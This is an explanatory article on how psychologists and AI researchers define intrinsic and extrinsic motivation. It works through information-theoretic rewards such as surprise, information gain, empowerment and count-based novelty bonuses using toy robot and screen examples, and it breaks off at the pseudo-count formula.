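# Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in artificial agents: information content, tasks and homeostatic needs

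## What do intrinsic and extrinsic motivation mean?

Intrinsic motivation is motivation to do something for its own sake, as when a child takes a clock apart to see what is inside. Extrinsic motivation is motivation to do something for what it brings, such as a wage, a meal or a good grade. Psychologists drew the distinction in the middle of the twentieth century to account for animals that explored and played when they had no apparent need to. Computer scientists have since applied it to machines that learn by trial and error, partly because they hope to build robots that keep learning when nobody has set them a task. Psychologists can ask people whether they enjoy a puzzle, but asking a robot would not be informative. Researchers have therefore had to work out what in a machine makes one motivation intrinsic and another extrinsic, and they do not all agree.

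### Agents and rewards

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves through trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and then receives a single number as its reward. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects cans. The robot observes whether its battery charge is high or low. It can then search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to base and recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects, minus a penalty if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery.

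A policy is a rule that links observations to actions, for example "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The agent adjusts its policy so as to raise its return, the total reward it can expect over the future. Suppose the robot collects three cans in the first step and two in the second, spends the third step recharging, and collects three more in the fourth. Its rewards are 3, 2, 0 and 3, and its return over the four steps is 8. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

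G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the same four steps come to 3 + 1.8 + 0 + 2.19, or about 7. Recharging brought no reward in the step when it happened, so a robot that counted only the current step's cans would never do it. Over more steps, though, recharging increases the total reward. This robot observes its battery's charge, but the charge isn't part of its reward, so it recharges only because that lets it collect more cans.

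The theory doesn't specify where the reward numbers come from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls whatever computes the reward the "critic" and points out that the mathematics takes its output as given. Almost any rule that turns situations into numbers will work. A designer can reward the robot for collecting cans, for having a full battery or for seeing something new, and use the same learning algorithm each time. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curious learning programs, pointed out in 1991 that the mechanism that serves ordinary goals can also serve curiosity. Barto grants that motivation in animals involves more than reward signals. Within reinforcement learning, though, the obvious place to look for a difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is the rule that produces the reward.

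### Measuring information

Some of those rules reward the agent for information, which requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is based on probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the agent expects an outcome. The less probable an outcome, the more the agent learns from seeing it. The information in an outcome with probability p is the negative logarithm, −log₂ p, in units called bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability ½, so it carries 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32.

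Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is before the toss. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The bent coin has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a fair coin lands behind a screen, and a lamp shines green for heads and red for tails. Before looking at the lamp, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the lamp is always right, seeing it removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between lamp and coin is 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour one time in ten, an observer who sees green is 90 per cent sure of heads. As with the bent coin, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain,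 so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the lamp's colour is chosen at random, the mutual information is zero. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

These quantities do not measure meaning. A lamp that is always wrong also supplies 1 bit, because an observer who knows it is always wrong can infer the result of the toss. A toss has the same entropy whether it decides who goes hungry or has no consequences.

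### Drives, and what they left out

For much of the twentieth century, experimental psychologists explained motivation by bodily need. Robert Woodworth borrowed the word "drive" from machinery, where it means the energy supply that sets a machine in motion, and Clark Hull built it into a general theory in 1943. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), Hull derived all drives from four physiological needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, a bodily deficit produces a drive, which makes the animal act, and any action that reduces the drive becomes more likely next time. Hull based this on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature or blood sugar within safe limits.

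Animals do many things that neither feed them nor spare them pain. Hull explained such behavior by secondary reinforcement. A neutral object or event that regularly accompanies the reduction of a drive becomes rewarding itself, as money does for people, but stops being rewarding unless the pairing recurs from time to time. The theory therefore makes a testable claim about exploration. If a well-fed animal explores, it must have learned to because exploring once led to food or safety, and the habit should fade when exploring no longer leads to either.

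Animal experiments contradicted Hull's account. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed rats crossing an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze. On Hull's account the grid should have deterred them, since the shock raised a drive and nothing on the far side reduced one. Montgomery later let rats whose needs were already satisfied choose between exploring a maze and returning to the nest, and they tended to explore. Robert Butler's monkeys learned to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around.

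The best-known of these experiments are Harry Harlow's, from 1950. Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle held shut by latches. Opening it brought no food, no water and no other payment. The monkeys worked at it for many hours all the same, and learned to unlatch it without error. The team put this down to a "strong and persistent manipulation drive". In a second paper that year, written alone, Harlow used the phrase "intrinsically motivated" in the title, and Ryan and colleagues take this as the first scientific use of the term. (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, credit the joint paper instead.)

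The puzzle result alone does not refute Hull's theory, because the monkeys might have found food earlier in life by pulling at things and still been acting on that association. Two further observations make this hard to believe. Young animals, including children, explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. The urge to explore also persists without being paired again with food or relief, whereas a secondary reinforcer would have lost its effect. Some theorists defended the theory differently, arguing that novelty makes animals anxious and that exploring a new object relieves the anxiety. But an anxious animal could more obviously find relief by staying away. Frightened animals generally explored less, and Harlow's monkeys seemed excited by new objects rather than afraid of them.

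The remaining option was to add more drives to the list. Montgomery proposed an exploratory drive in papers of 1952 and 1954, Butler proposed a drive for visual exploration, and someone else proposed a drive to avoid boredom. *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (Hebb, 1955) describes an experiment in which Bexton, Heron and Scott paid students $20 a day, with room and board, to lie down, seeing nothing and hearing and touching very little. The students tolerated this for four to eight hours, then grew steadily more unhappy. Some repeatedly asked to hear a recording of an old stock-market report, and one left for a hard-labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day. Hebb thought a drive to seek varied stimulation would explain these results quite well, but also warned that "we must not multiply drives beyond reason".

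White (1959) argued in *Motivation reconsidered* that the new drives were not drives, and Barto gives the reasons. Exploring and manipulating do not correct a tissue deficit. They tend to tail off gradually, with no point of completion comparable to finishing a meal. An animal that seeks novelty also seems to find an increase in the supposed drive rewarding, whereas animals do not try to become hungrier. If boredom is a fall in the exploratory drive, then by Hull's principle it should be the reward for exploring, but nobody thinks it is.

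The objection about tissue deficits is partly a matter of words, since a drive theorist could widen the definition. The objection about increase is harder to answer, because hunger pushes an animal back towards a fixed state, while curiosity often pushes it away from one. White proposed treating exploration, manipulation and play together as the pursuit of competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment. This motive is active in the waking time not taken up by hunger, thirst and danger. White thought the homeostatic theories were incomplete rather than false.

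### Inherent satisfaction and separable outcomes

Most later writers quote the definitions in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000). A person is intrinsically motivated when doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence", and extrinsically motivated "whenever an activity is done in order to attain some separable outcome". Money, praise and the avoidance of punishment are separable because a person could in principle have them without the activity, while the fun of solving a puzzle is not separable because it consists in solving the puzzle.

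Ryan and Deci also trace the definition to objections to two earlier theories. B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists held that external rewards control all behaviour. Their critics replied that some activities are rewarding in themselves, which led researchers to look for the features that make a task interesting. Hull held that physiological drives explain all behaviour. His critics replied that people also have psychological needs, and tried to identify them. Ryan and Deci mainly take this second approach. Much of the work on machines has followed the first, and is about which properties of an experience make it interesting.

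Experimenters commonly measure intrinsic motivation by free choice. They tell participants that the work on a task is over, leave them alone with the task and some other things to do, and record how long they spend on it. Since participants no longer expect payment or approval, experimenters treat more time on the task as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation. This test works poorly for reinforcement learning agents. Left alone, the can-collecting robot will keep collecting cans as long as its critic rewards it for them, and the time it spends indicates how large the reward is but not whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic.

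### Intrinsic does not mean internal

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish the kind of reward (intrinsic or extrinsic) from where it originates (internal or external). Engineers have often used "intrinsic" for any reward that the robot computes for itself and "extrinsic" for any that arrives from outside, which Oudeyer and Kaplan regard as confusing the two distinctions.

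They explain the difference with a child who does homework thoroughly, building on an example of Ryan and Deci's. The child may be afraid of what the parents will do otherwise. That motivation is external, since the sanction comes from other people, and extrinsic, since the point of the work is to avoid the sanction. Or the child may believe that good schoolwork will lead to a dream job. That motivation is internal, since nobody else is applying pressure, but still extrinsic, since the job is an outcome separate from the homework. Or the child may find a maths problem as much fun as a video game. That motivation is both internal and intrinsic. Real children mix these motives. An intrinsic motive can also give rise to extrinsic ones. For example, a child who loves tennis will cycle to the court even without much liking cycling.

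A machine's motivation could be both intrinsic and external, which is not true in any version of the homework story. For example, an engineer might have a separate computer calculate how novel each of a robot's camera images is and send the robot that number as its reward. If the location of the calculation doesn't affect the kind of reward, moving the calculation into the robot's own processor doesn't make the reward any more intrinsic.

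Hunger is the most important case for artificial agents because it is easy to misclassify. It is an extrinsic motivation, even though both the deficit and the machinery that registers it are in the body. An animal looks for food in order to have the food, which is an outcome separate from the looking. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore give the search for food or water, to keep the body's metabolism in balance, as a typical motivation that is not intrinsic. A robot that monitors its own battery and rewards itself for charging is also extrinsically motivated.

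Singh, Lewis and colleagues observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including the ones that food produces. The value of food depends on how full the animal already is, and the value of Harlow's puzzle to a monkey depended on the puzzle itself, so each kind of motivation depends on both the animal's internal state and the outside world. In the textbook picture, reward reaches the agent from its "environment". Barto explains that the agent in this picture is only the part of a robot that learns from reward. The environment includes the rest of the robot, such as its battery and critic, so a reward from the environment can be internal to the robot.

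### Three things a reward can track

The can-collecting robot illustrates the rewards that researchers compare. In Sutton and Barto's description, it receives a task reward, which measures its success at something its owner wants done. A designer could instead reward it for keeping its battery close to a target charge, whether or not it ever picks up a can. This is a reward for meeting a need, the artificial counterpart of hunger. Or the designer could reward the robot for each bit of uncertainty it removes by looking down a corridor, and give the same reward for an empty corridor as for one full of cans.

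Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, classes both the need and the task as extrinsic. Extrinsic motivations serve to acquire material resources in animals and to accomplish the user's goals in robots, while intrinsic motivations serve to acquire knowledge and skills that become useful later. Oudeyer and Kaplan base their definition on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's idea of collative variables rather than on function. These variables are properties, such as novelty and surprise, that exist only through a comparison between pieces of information. Baldassarre also describes an observable difference in timing. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back when blood sugar falls, and a reward for charging would likewise return each time the battery ran down. The reward for learning what a corridor contains, however, tends to disappear for good once the robot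 has learned it, unless the robot forgets.

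## What does it mean to be motivated by information content alone?

### Properties that exist only by comparison

Berlyne introduced the word "collative" while trying to explain what animals and people stop to examine. In a 1965 book, which Oudeyer and Kaplan quote at length, he accepted that loudness, colour, pitch and past association with food or pain have some effect. But he thought another group of properties mattered most: novelty, change, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity, ambiguity and indistinctness. He called these collative because to collate is to compare, and a light's novelty, unlike its colour, depends on how it compares with lights the observer has already seen.

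The comparison may be between present and past, as when a familiar tune takes a wrong turn, or between parts of one scene, as when a drawing puts a bird's head on a dog's body. Berlyne held that information theory could describe all of these. An ambiguous figure leaves out information that the viewer would need. Seeing part of a complex pattern leaves the viewer unsure what the rest will look like. In a surprise, what the viewer perceives conflicts with what they expected. Berlyne meant subjective uncertainty, which depends on the observer's own probabilities. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, someone who knows this gets about 0.15 bits from seeing heads, while someone who thinks the coin is fair gets 1 bit.

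Berlyne separated intrinsic from extrinsic motivation partly by anatomy. He called hunger, thirst, sexual excitement and injury sources of extrinsic motivation because they involve organs other than the senses and the nervous system. Extrinsic motives can also prompt inquiry, so wanting information is not enough to make a motive intrinsic. A person may look for information to solve a practical problem or to gain the social status that learning brings, and Berlyne counted both as extrinsic.

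Anatomy is hard to use to separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation in a robot, because its battery gauge and camera both send numbers to the same processor. Oudeyer and Kaplan kept Berlyne's idea of comparison but replaced the anatomical criterion with the condition that the motivation not depend on what the signals mean.

### Why not keep the older definition?

In one sentence of their 2008 paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan objected that sorting motives by whether the outcome is separable, as Ryan and Deci do, "can be circular". Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) repeat the objection in nearly the same words in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* and call Berlyne's account noncircular.

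A jigsaw shows how the definition might be circular. If a girl doing one enjoys jigsaws, completing the picture is part of the activity, but if she wants the picture for her wall, it is a separable outcome. To tell which it is, an observer has to know what satisfies her, yet the definition was supposed to explain what inherent satisfaction is.

Psychologists can test whether a girl is doing a jigsaw only to see the picture by giher the finished picture and checking whether she still wants to do the jigsaw. If she does, the picture was not her only reason. This test doesn't work on a reinforcement learning agent, because everything it does serves to raise its return. Suppose a designer gives a robot the maximum reward at every step, whatever it does. Its learning rule then no longer favours any action over any other. A curious robot will stop exploring, just as a can-collecting robot will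 stop collecting, so by this test both were extrinsically motivated.

Barto and Şimşek reach a similar impasse in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. On one reading, a reinforcement learner is clearly extrinsically motivated, and on another, "all reward is intrinsic". Kaplan and Oudeyer had earlier relied, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, on the idea that an intrinsically motivating activity brings no apparent reward except the activity itself. But a reinforcement learner always has an apparent reward, since anyone can find the line of code that computes it.

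So for machines, circularity is probably a lesser problem than vagueness. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, complained that the psychologists' approaches, once put in terms of reinforcement learning, are "not operational", meaning that an engineer could not build anything from them. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) makes the same complaint about words such as "fun" and "challenge", because psychologists do not agree on what they mean. Some psychologists have come to a similar view of their own theory. *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling* finds four different ideas of competence in the key texts of Ryan and Deci's school, and a person can have one without the others.

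### The definition of 2008

Oudeyer and Kaplan call an activity or situation intrinsically motivating when its interest comes mainly from a "comparison of information from different stimuli" and arises "independently of their semantics". A robot receives and sends streams of numbers, called channels, such as the brightness of one pixel or the angle of a joint. A channel's semantics are what its numbers stand for. A reward rule that relies on the fact that a channel measures energy, temperature or colour does not qualify.

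Neither condition is enough alone. Hunger also involves a comparison between current blood sugar and a target, but that comparison matters because of what the number measures. A designer could instead give a robot one point at every step, whatever happens. This reward doesn't depend on what any channel means, but it involves no comparison, so it gives the robot nothing to be interested in.

The word "stimuli" now covers more than it did for Berlyne, who wrote about the external environment. Oudeyer and Kaplan include imaginary stimuli and what they call internal "software" sensors. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) also includes bodily variables such as temperature and thirst. A robot can therefore be intrinsically motivated to investigate its own battery, for example if it earns reward for working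 out why the charge is falling at an odd rate. A reward for having a full battery would be extrinsic, even though both rewards use the same gauge.

A common gloss describes an agent as intrinsically motivated when it is moved by "the information content alone, or the experience resulting from the action". The second half is much broader than Oudeyer and Kaplan's original definition, because it includes experiences that don't depend on comparing information, such as warmth from sitting by a fire or sweetness from eating sugar. But the word "alone" is stricter than their "primarily".

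Later researchers have mostly kept the condition about meaning. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, list "independence of a priori semantics" among the properties that formal models of intrinsic motivation share. Aubret and colleagues require that the agent have no prior knowledge of what its observations mean. They add that an extrinsic reward, by contrast, comes from a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience.

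That contrast classifies rewards slightly differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan's catalogue includes a reward for synchronicity, meaning that many channels vary together over a short time. A robot banging a drum would receive it, since the arm's movement, the noise and the vibration coincide. The reward doesn't use what the robot has learned, and Oudeyer and Kaplan describe rewards of this type as typically fixed. They class it as intrinsic because it compares signals without regard to their meaning, but it looks extrinsic by the criterion of previous experience.

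### Renaming the sensors

We can check the condition about meaning with a relabelling test. We take a record of everything a robot sensed, rename the data consistently, keep the reward rule the same, and see whether the rewards change.

For example, suppose a robot has a battery sensor and a light sensor, each of which reads either high or low. Over eight steps, the battery sensor reads high six times and then low twice, while the light sensor alternates, starting with low. If the robot earns a point whenever the channel named "battery" reads high, it earns 6 points. Swapping the two names, so that the light readings arrive under the name "battery", reduces its score to 4, even though nothing that happened to the robot has changed. Swapping "high" and "low" on the battery sensor instead reduces the score to 2, and the robot earns both points when its battery is low.

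Suppose instead that the robot's reward at each step is the surprise of its pair of readings, −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of steps in the record with that pair. A high battery with low light occurs in three of the eight steps, as does a high battery with high light, so each of these pairs gives a reward of 1.42 bits. The two pairs with a low battery occur once each and give 3 bits. The average reward over the eight steps is 1.81 bits. The swap renames the pairs but doesn't change their frequencies, so the reward at every step stays the same.

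The reward rule has to stay fixed during the renaming, because otherwise every reward would pass the test. If the designer changed "battery" to "light" in the rule as well as in the data, the charging reward would come out at 6 again. The renaming also has to cover the robot's whole history. If an engineer crossed the wires halfway through the robot's life, the robot would make many wrong predictions and earn a large reward for surprise, so the right comparison is with a robot whose wires were crossed from the beginning.

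Whether an agent is motivated by information content alone depends on its reward, not on the behaviour that results. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) includes a theory in which an agent seeks the greatest entropy over its possible paths of actions and states, roughly the widest variety of things to do and places to be. Extrinsic rewards are then only a means to this. Such a robot would still recharge, even though its reward rule has no term for electricity, because a flat battery would leave very few paths open to it.

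### When the units matter

The renaming did not change surprise because the formula for surprise contains probabilities and no sensor readings. The same is true of entropy. A light sensor that reads dark half the time, dim a quarter of the time and bright a quarter of the time has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and it still does if the three readings are renamed 7, 2 and 40. Mutual information is a difference between entropies, so it doesn't change either. However, the renaming must be one-to-one. If dim and bright were given the same name, the entropy would fall to 1 bit.

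Many curious robots don't use probabilities. They make a single prediction, and their reward is the distance, often squared, between the prediction and what they then observe. Suppose a robot expects 20 °C in the workshop and finds 25 °C, for a squared error of 25. In the corridor it predicts the temperature correctly but misjudges the brightness by 7 units, for a squared error of 49, so it prefers the corridor. If its thermometer read in Fahrenheit instead, it would expect 68 °F in the workshop and find 77 °F, for a squared error of 81. It would then prefer the workshop, even though the rooms and its knowledge of them are the same.

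Entropy itself becomes sensitive to units when a quantity varies continuously. Aubret and colleagues give the formula for this case, in which an integral replaces the sum:

H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is a density, the probability per unit of the quantity, so its value depends on the unit. A voltage that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 volt has an entropy of 0 bits. In millivolts the range is 0 to 1,000 and the entropy is 9.97 bits. In kilovolts the entropy is −9.97 bits, whereas the entropy of a coin toss or die roll is never negative.

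Changing the unit of a voltage adds the same amount to its entropy in every situation, so the ranking of situations by entropy stays the same. A nonlinear change of scale can reverse that ranking. Suppose the brightness in a dark room varies evenly between 1 and 3 units, and in a bright room between 100 and 104. The entropies are 1 bit and 2 bits, so a robot that seeks high entropy goes to the bright room. With a sensor that registers doublings of brightness, the entropies become about 0.6 and −4.1 bits, and the robot goes to the dark room. Mutual information avoids this problem even for continuous quantities, because it is a difference between two entropies. Switching from volts to millivolts adds 9.97 bits to both, which leaves the difference unchanged. The effects of smooth one-to-one changes of scale cancel out in the same way.

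| Reward | Swap two channel names | Shuffle the values of one channel | Change the units of one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point when "battery" reads above a fixed level | changes | changes | changes |
| Surprise over all channels, discrete readings | same | same | same |
| Mutual information between actions and all later readings | same | same | same |
| Distance between predicted and observed readings | same | changes | changes |

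The last row is awkward for Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, because they list prediction error among the intrinsic rewards. A defender of the definition could argue that 77 °F and 25 °C mean the same thing, so a reward that differs between them depends on the arbitrary size of a degree rather than the meaning of the reading. Oudeyer and Kaplan also refer to the "intrinsic mathematical structure of the values of stimuli", which could reasonably include distances. In a preprint of their survey, Aubret and colleagues (2022) state that intrinsic rewards "are not restricted to information measures".

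Under this reply, prediction error still counts as intrinsic, but we can no longer claim that such a robot responds to information content alone. Engineers can partly fix this problem by dividing each error by the sensor's typical variation. If the workshop temperature has a standard deviation of 2.5 °C (4.5 °F), an error of 5 °C (9 °F) is 2 standard deviations on either thermometer. This works for changes of unit but not for sensors with a logarithmic scale.

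### Somebody has to choose the channels

Oudeyer and Kaplan allow a reward to use only some of a robot's channels. In the eight-step record, a reward for surprise in the battery channel alone averages 0.81 bits. Swapping the names of the battery and light channels raises the average to 1 bit, because the reward then uses the light's readings, which are less predictable. The formula is purely informational, but the designer chose the channel it applies to, perhaps because batteries matter.

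They also allow channels whose content is already interpreted, such as whether a camera image contains a face, or who is speaking. A robot with a face channel will find a face in an empty room surprising. A robot that receives only pixels may find it no more surprising than a moving curtain. The robots differ because an engineer thought faces were worth detecting.

A designer who is free enough to choose the channels can make an information reward imitate a task reward. For example, the designer could give the can-collecting robot a display that shows a new random three-digit number each time it picks up a can and otherwise doesn't change, then reward the robot for surprise in that channel. Each can yields about 10 bits of surprise and nothing else yields any, so the robot collects cans as diligently as it would if it were rewarded directly for each can. However, renaming the digits would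 not change the reward.

A defender of the test could reply that the robot collects cans in order to see the numbers, much as a child asks for a particular cereal to get the surprise toy in the box. Its interest in the numbers would then be intrinsic and its collecting extrinsic. That seems right insofar as the robot would stop collecting cans if the display broke. But it also means that we learn little about whose purposes the robot serves by knowing that it passes the test.

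Biehl and colleagues take a more favourable view of the dependence on sensors. They describe intrinsic motivations as "usually universal yet sensitive in regards to an agent's embodiment", and count this as an advantage. The same formula can be used in a robot with wheels or a robot with legs, and each will find different things to do. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes robots rewarded for predictive information, which measures how much information past sensor readings contain about the next one. The robots showed a wide range of behaviours that depended on both their surroundings and their bodies. On this view, meaning comes from the design of the senses rather than from the motive. Meaning enters through the senses in animals too, because their eyes and ears evolved to register what mattered to their ancestors.

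The reply works well against the face channel, which is one of many and gets no special treatment in the reward. It is weaker where the reward rule singles out a channel. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes describe an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka that falls between these cases. Monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward on each trial, and could first look at one of two cues. One cue indicated which reward was coming and the other was random. The monkeys soon preferred the informative cue, and in a later study monkeys gave up a little juice for such a cue. Their preference looks intrinsic, since they could not use the information to improve the reward. But the information was always about a reward, so these results do not settle whether the monkeys would have wanted information as much if it had been about something that never mattered to them.

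The agent's way of learning matters as well as its sensors. Surprise depends on the agent's own probabilities, as Berlyne insisted, and those come from whatever model the agent learns with. A program that counts how often each reading occurs will arrive at the same probabilities whatever the readings are called. But many image-processing networks are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related. If an engineer scrambles the pixels in the same way for the robot's whole life, such a network will learn more slowly and its surprises will be different. A robot that uses the formula for surprise may therefore fail the relabelling test, even though the formula itself passes.

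### How much is "primarily"?

Berlyne wrote that intrinsic motivation depends "primarily" on collative properties, and Oudeyer and Kaplan kept the word. Neither gave a threshold. The question comes up constantly in practice, because the usual way to combine the two kinds of reward, as Aubret and colleagues explain, is a weighted sum:

r = α·r_int + β·r_ext

r_int is the intrinsic reward, r_ext is the extrinsic reward, and the designer sets the weights α and β. Suppose both weights are 1, and a robot in its first week in a building gains 8 bits of information and collects 2 cans per hour. Information makes up 80 per cent of its reward. Some months later, the robot knows the building well and gains only half a bit per hour while still collecting 2 cans, so information makes up 20 per cent. The robot has changed from being primarily intrinsically motivated to being primarily extrinsically motivated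 under the same formula.

A motive can supply most of an agent's reward without affecting its choices. Information supplies 80 per cent of the robot's reward, but if every corridor in the building offered 8 bits an hour, information would give the robot no reason to prefer one corridor to another. It would choose based only on the cans.

The easiest reply is to apply the definition to each term of the sum separately rather than to the robot as a whole. The word "primarily" then matters only for rewards that can't be split this way, such as one that multiplies how surprising a sound is by how loud it is. Berlyne knew that intensity affects what animals explore, and he may have chosen the word to allow for such cases.

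### A liking for the familiar

Oudeyer and Kaplan's catalogue includes a reward of C/E, where C is a constant and E is the error in the robot's prediction, so smaller errors bring larger rewards. A robot with an error of 0.01 facing a blank wall and 2 facing a busy street gets 200 times as much reward from the wall, and will stay there. Oudeyer and Kaplan think it would be "sound" to call this motivation intrinsic, even though it will typically not make the robot explore. They note that people too are sometimes drawn to what they know.

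A reward for familiarity qualifies under the definition because it uses the same comparison as the reward for novelty, with the preference reversed, and makes no more use of meaning. Much stranger rewards also qualify. For example, a robot could earn a point whenever the number of different readings it has seen is odd. That number comes from comparing each reading with earlier ones, and renaming the readings would not change it, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding an activity fun for that reason.

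A defender can answer that the definition identifies a class of rewards without predicting the behaviour they will produce. Oudeyer and Kaplan say the same of their catalogue, which is meant to show the variety of possible mechanisms. But psychologists introduced the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain why monkeys take latches apart and rats cross electrified grids, and a robot that stares at a wall does nothing similar. Anyone who defines intrinsic motivation by its function, gaining knowledge and skills, will want to exclude that robot.

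### Interest that depends on meaning

Human curiosity often seems to be about meaning. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes report an experiment in which people paid more for the answers to trivia questions that made them more curious. In another, people looked sooner at the place where such an answer would appear. Their chapter attributes the value of a source of information to "semantic and epistemic factors", which is hard to reconcile with a definition Oudeyer co-wrote eight years earlier.

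The relabelling test offers a way to reconcile them. People won't be curious about the answer to a trivia question written in a secret code if they lack the key. But the test requires relabelling a person's whole history, not just one question. Someone who had grown up with the coded words, in all the same circumstances, would have the same expectations and gap in their knowledge, and presumably the same curiosity. On this view, meaning contributes to what people expect, and their interest comes from comparing those expectations with what they find.

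This is harder to apply to systems whose measure of what is interesting comes from people. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built OMNI, which trains an agent on tasks where its success rate is changing and which a language model rates as interesting, given what the agent can already do. They added the language model because an agent that follows only its own progress can keep practising trivial variants of the same task. In SENSEI, by Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), a model trained on pictures and text compares pairs of images from an agent's earlier exploration and picks the more interesting image in each pair. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions are used to reward the agent. The agent also receives a reward for situations it cannot yet predict well.

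OMNI and SENSEI both fail the relabelling test as it would apply to an ordinary robot. Replacing the names of OMNI's tasks with nonsense words, or scrambling the pixels of SENSEI's images, makes their judgments of interest worthless. Sancaktar and colleagues nevertheless describe SENSEI as giving agents an intrinsic motivation for semantically meaningful behaviour, which is a contradiction in terms under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic motivation.

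The simplest way to defend the definition is to call these judgments extrinsic. They reflect human taste, and an agent that follows them is doing what people would like it to do, even if nobody has given it a particular task. SENSEI's reward for unpredictable situations can still count as intrinsic because it is a separate term. This defence is consistent, but the definition then excludes some of the systems whose exploration looks most like a child's.

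The reply that worked for trivia does not work here, because the instruction to the language model is part of the reward rule, and the rule has to stay as written. On that reply, the text that the model learned from is part of its history. If the engineers had put all of that text into code before training, along with the names of the tasks, the model would have learned the same relations between words and could have made the same judgments. But the instruction contains the ordinary word "interesting", which would mean nothing to a model trained on coded text. Like "battery" in the charging reward, the word picks out one thing among many because of what it stands for. If the designers replaced it with "profitable", the same programs would lead the agent to pursue something else.

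## How is information turned into a reward?

Many reward formulas fit the information-content definition, and they can assign very different rewards to the same experience. Some compare what an agent observes with what it expected. Others compare its beliefs before and after an observation, or its actions with what followed them.

### Four screens

An agent sits in front of one screen at a time. At each look it either presses a button or leaves it alone, and the screen then shows a 0 or a 1. There are four screens:

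- Screen A always shows 0, and the agent knows this.
- Screen B shows the result of a coin toss, and the agent knows that the coin is fair.
- Screen C shows the same digit every time. The agent knows this too, but not which digit it is, and gives 0 and 1 equal odds.
- Screen D is a lamp that shows 1 if the agent pressed the button and 0 if it didn't. The agent knows how the lamp is wired.

The button has no effect on A, B or C. Someone else moves the agent between screens, so its only choice is whether to press the button. If it could also turn to another screen, it would have some control over what it saw at every screen.

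The table gives three rewards in bits. Surprise measures how improbable the digit was, information gain measures how much the agent learned about how the screen works, and empowerment measures how much control the button gives the agent.

| Screen | Surprise, 1st look | Surprise, 2nd look | Information gain, 1st look | Information gain, 2nd look | Empowerment, 1st look | Empowerment, 2nd look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
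| A (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (fair coin) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (unknown digit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (lamp) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that seeks surprise will do best at B, where it earns 1 bit per look forever. One that seeks information gain has a reason to look at C, but only once. One that seeks empowerment will prefer D as long as the lamp works.

### Counting and surprise

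The simplest reward for novelty uses a count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit, the usual bonus is

r = β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. Strehl and Littman used this form in 2008, and other researchers have used 1/N(s). A stricter version gives 1 point for the first visit to a state and nothing afterwards. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, liken this to the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city by the shortest route.

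Suppose each combination of screen and digit is a state, and β is 1. The first look at any screen earns 1. A second look at A or C earns 0.71, because the digit is the same as before. At B the coin may land the other way, so the second look earns 0.85 on average. At D the agent can guarantee another 1 by doing the opposite of what it did with the button the first time. The first look at A earns as much as the first look at C, although the agent already knew what A would show, because the reward depends only on how often the agent has visited a state.

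Counting breaks down when an agent has a camera, since it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2016, the pseudo-count, which Aubret and colleagues include in their survey. A program learns how probable each image is. When an image arrives, the program notes its probability ρ, trains on the image once, and notes the new probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is

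N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

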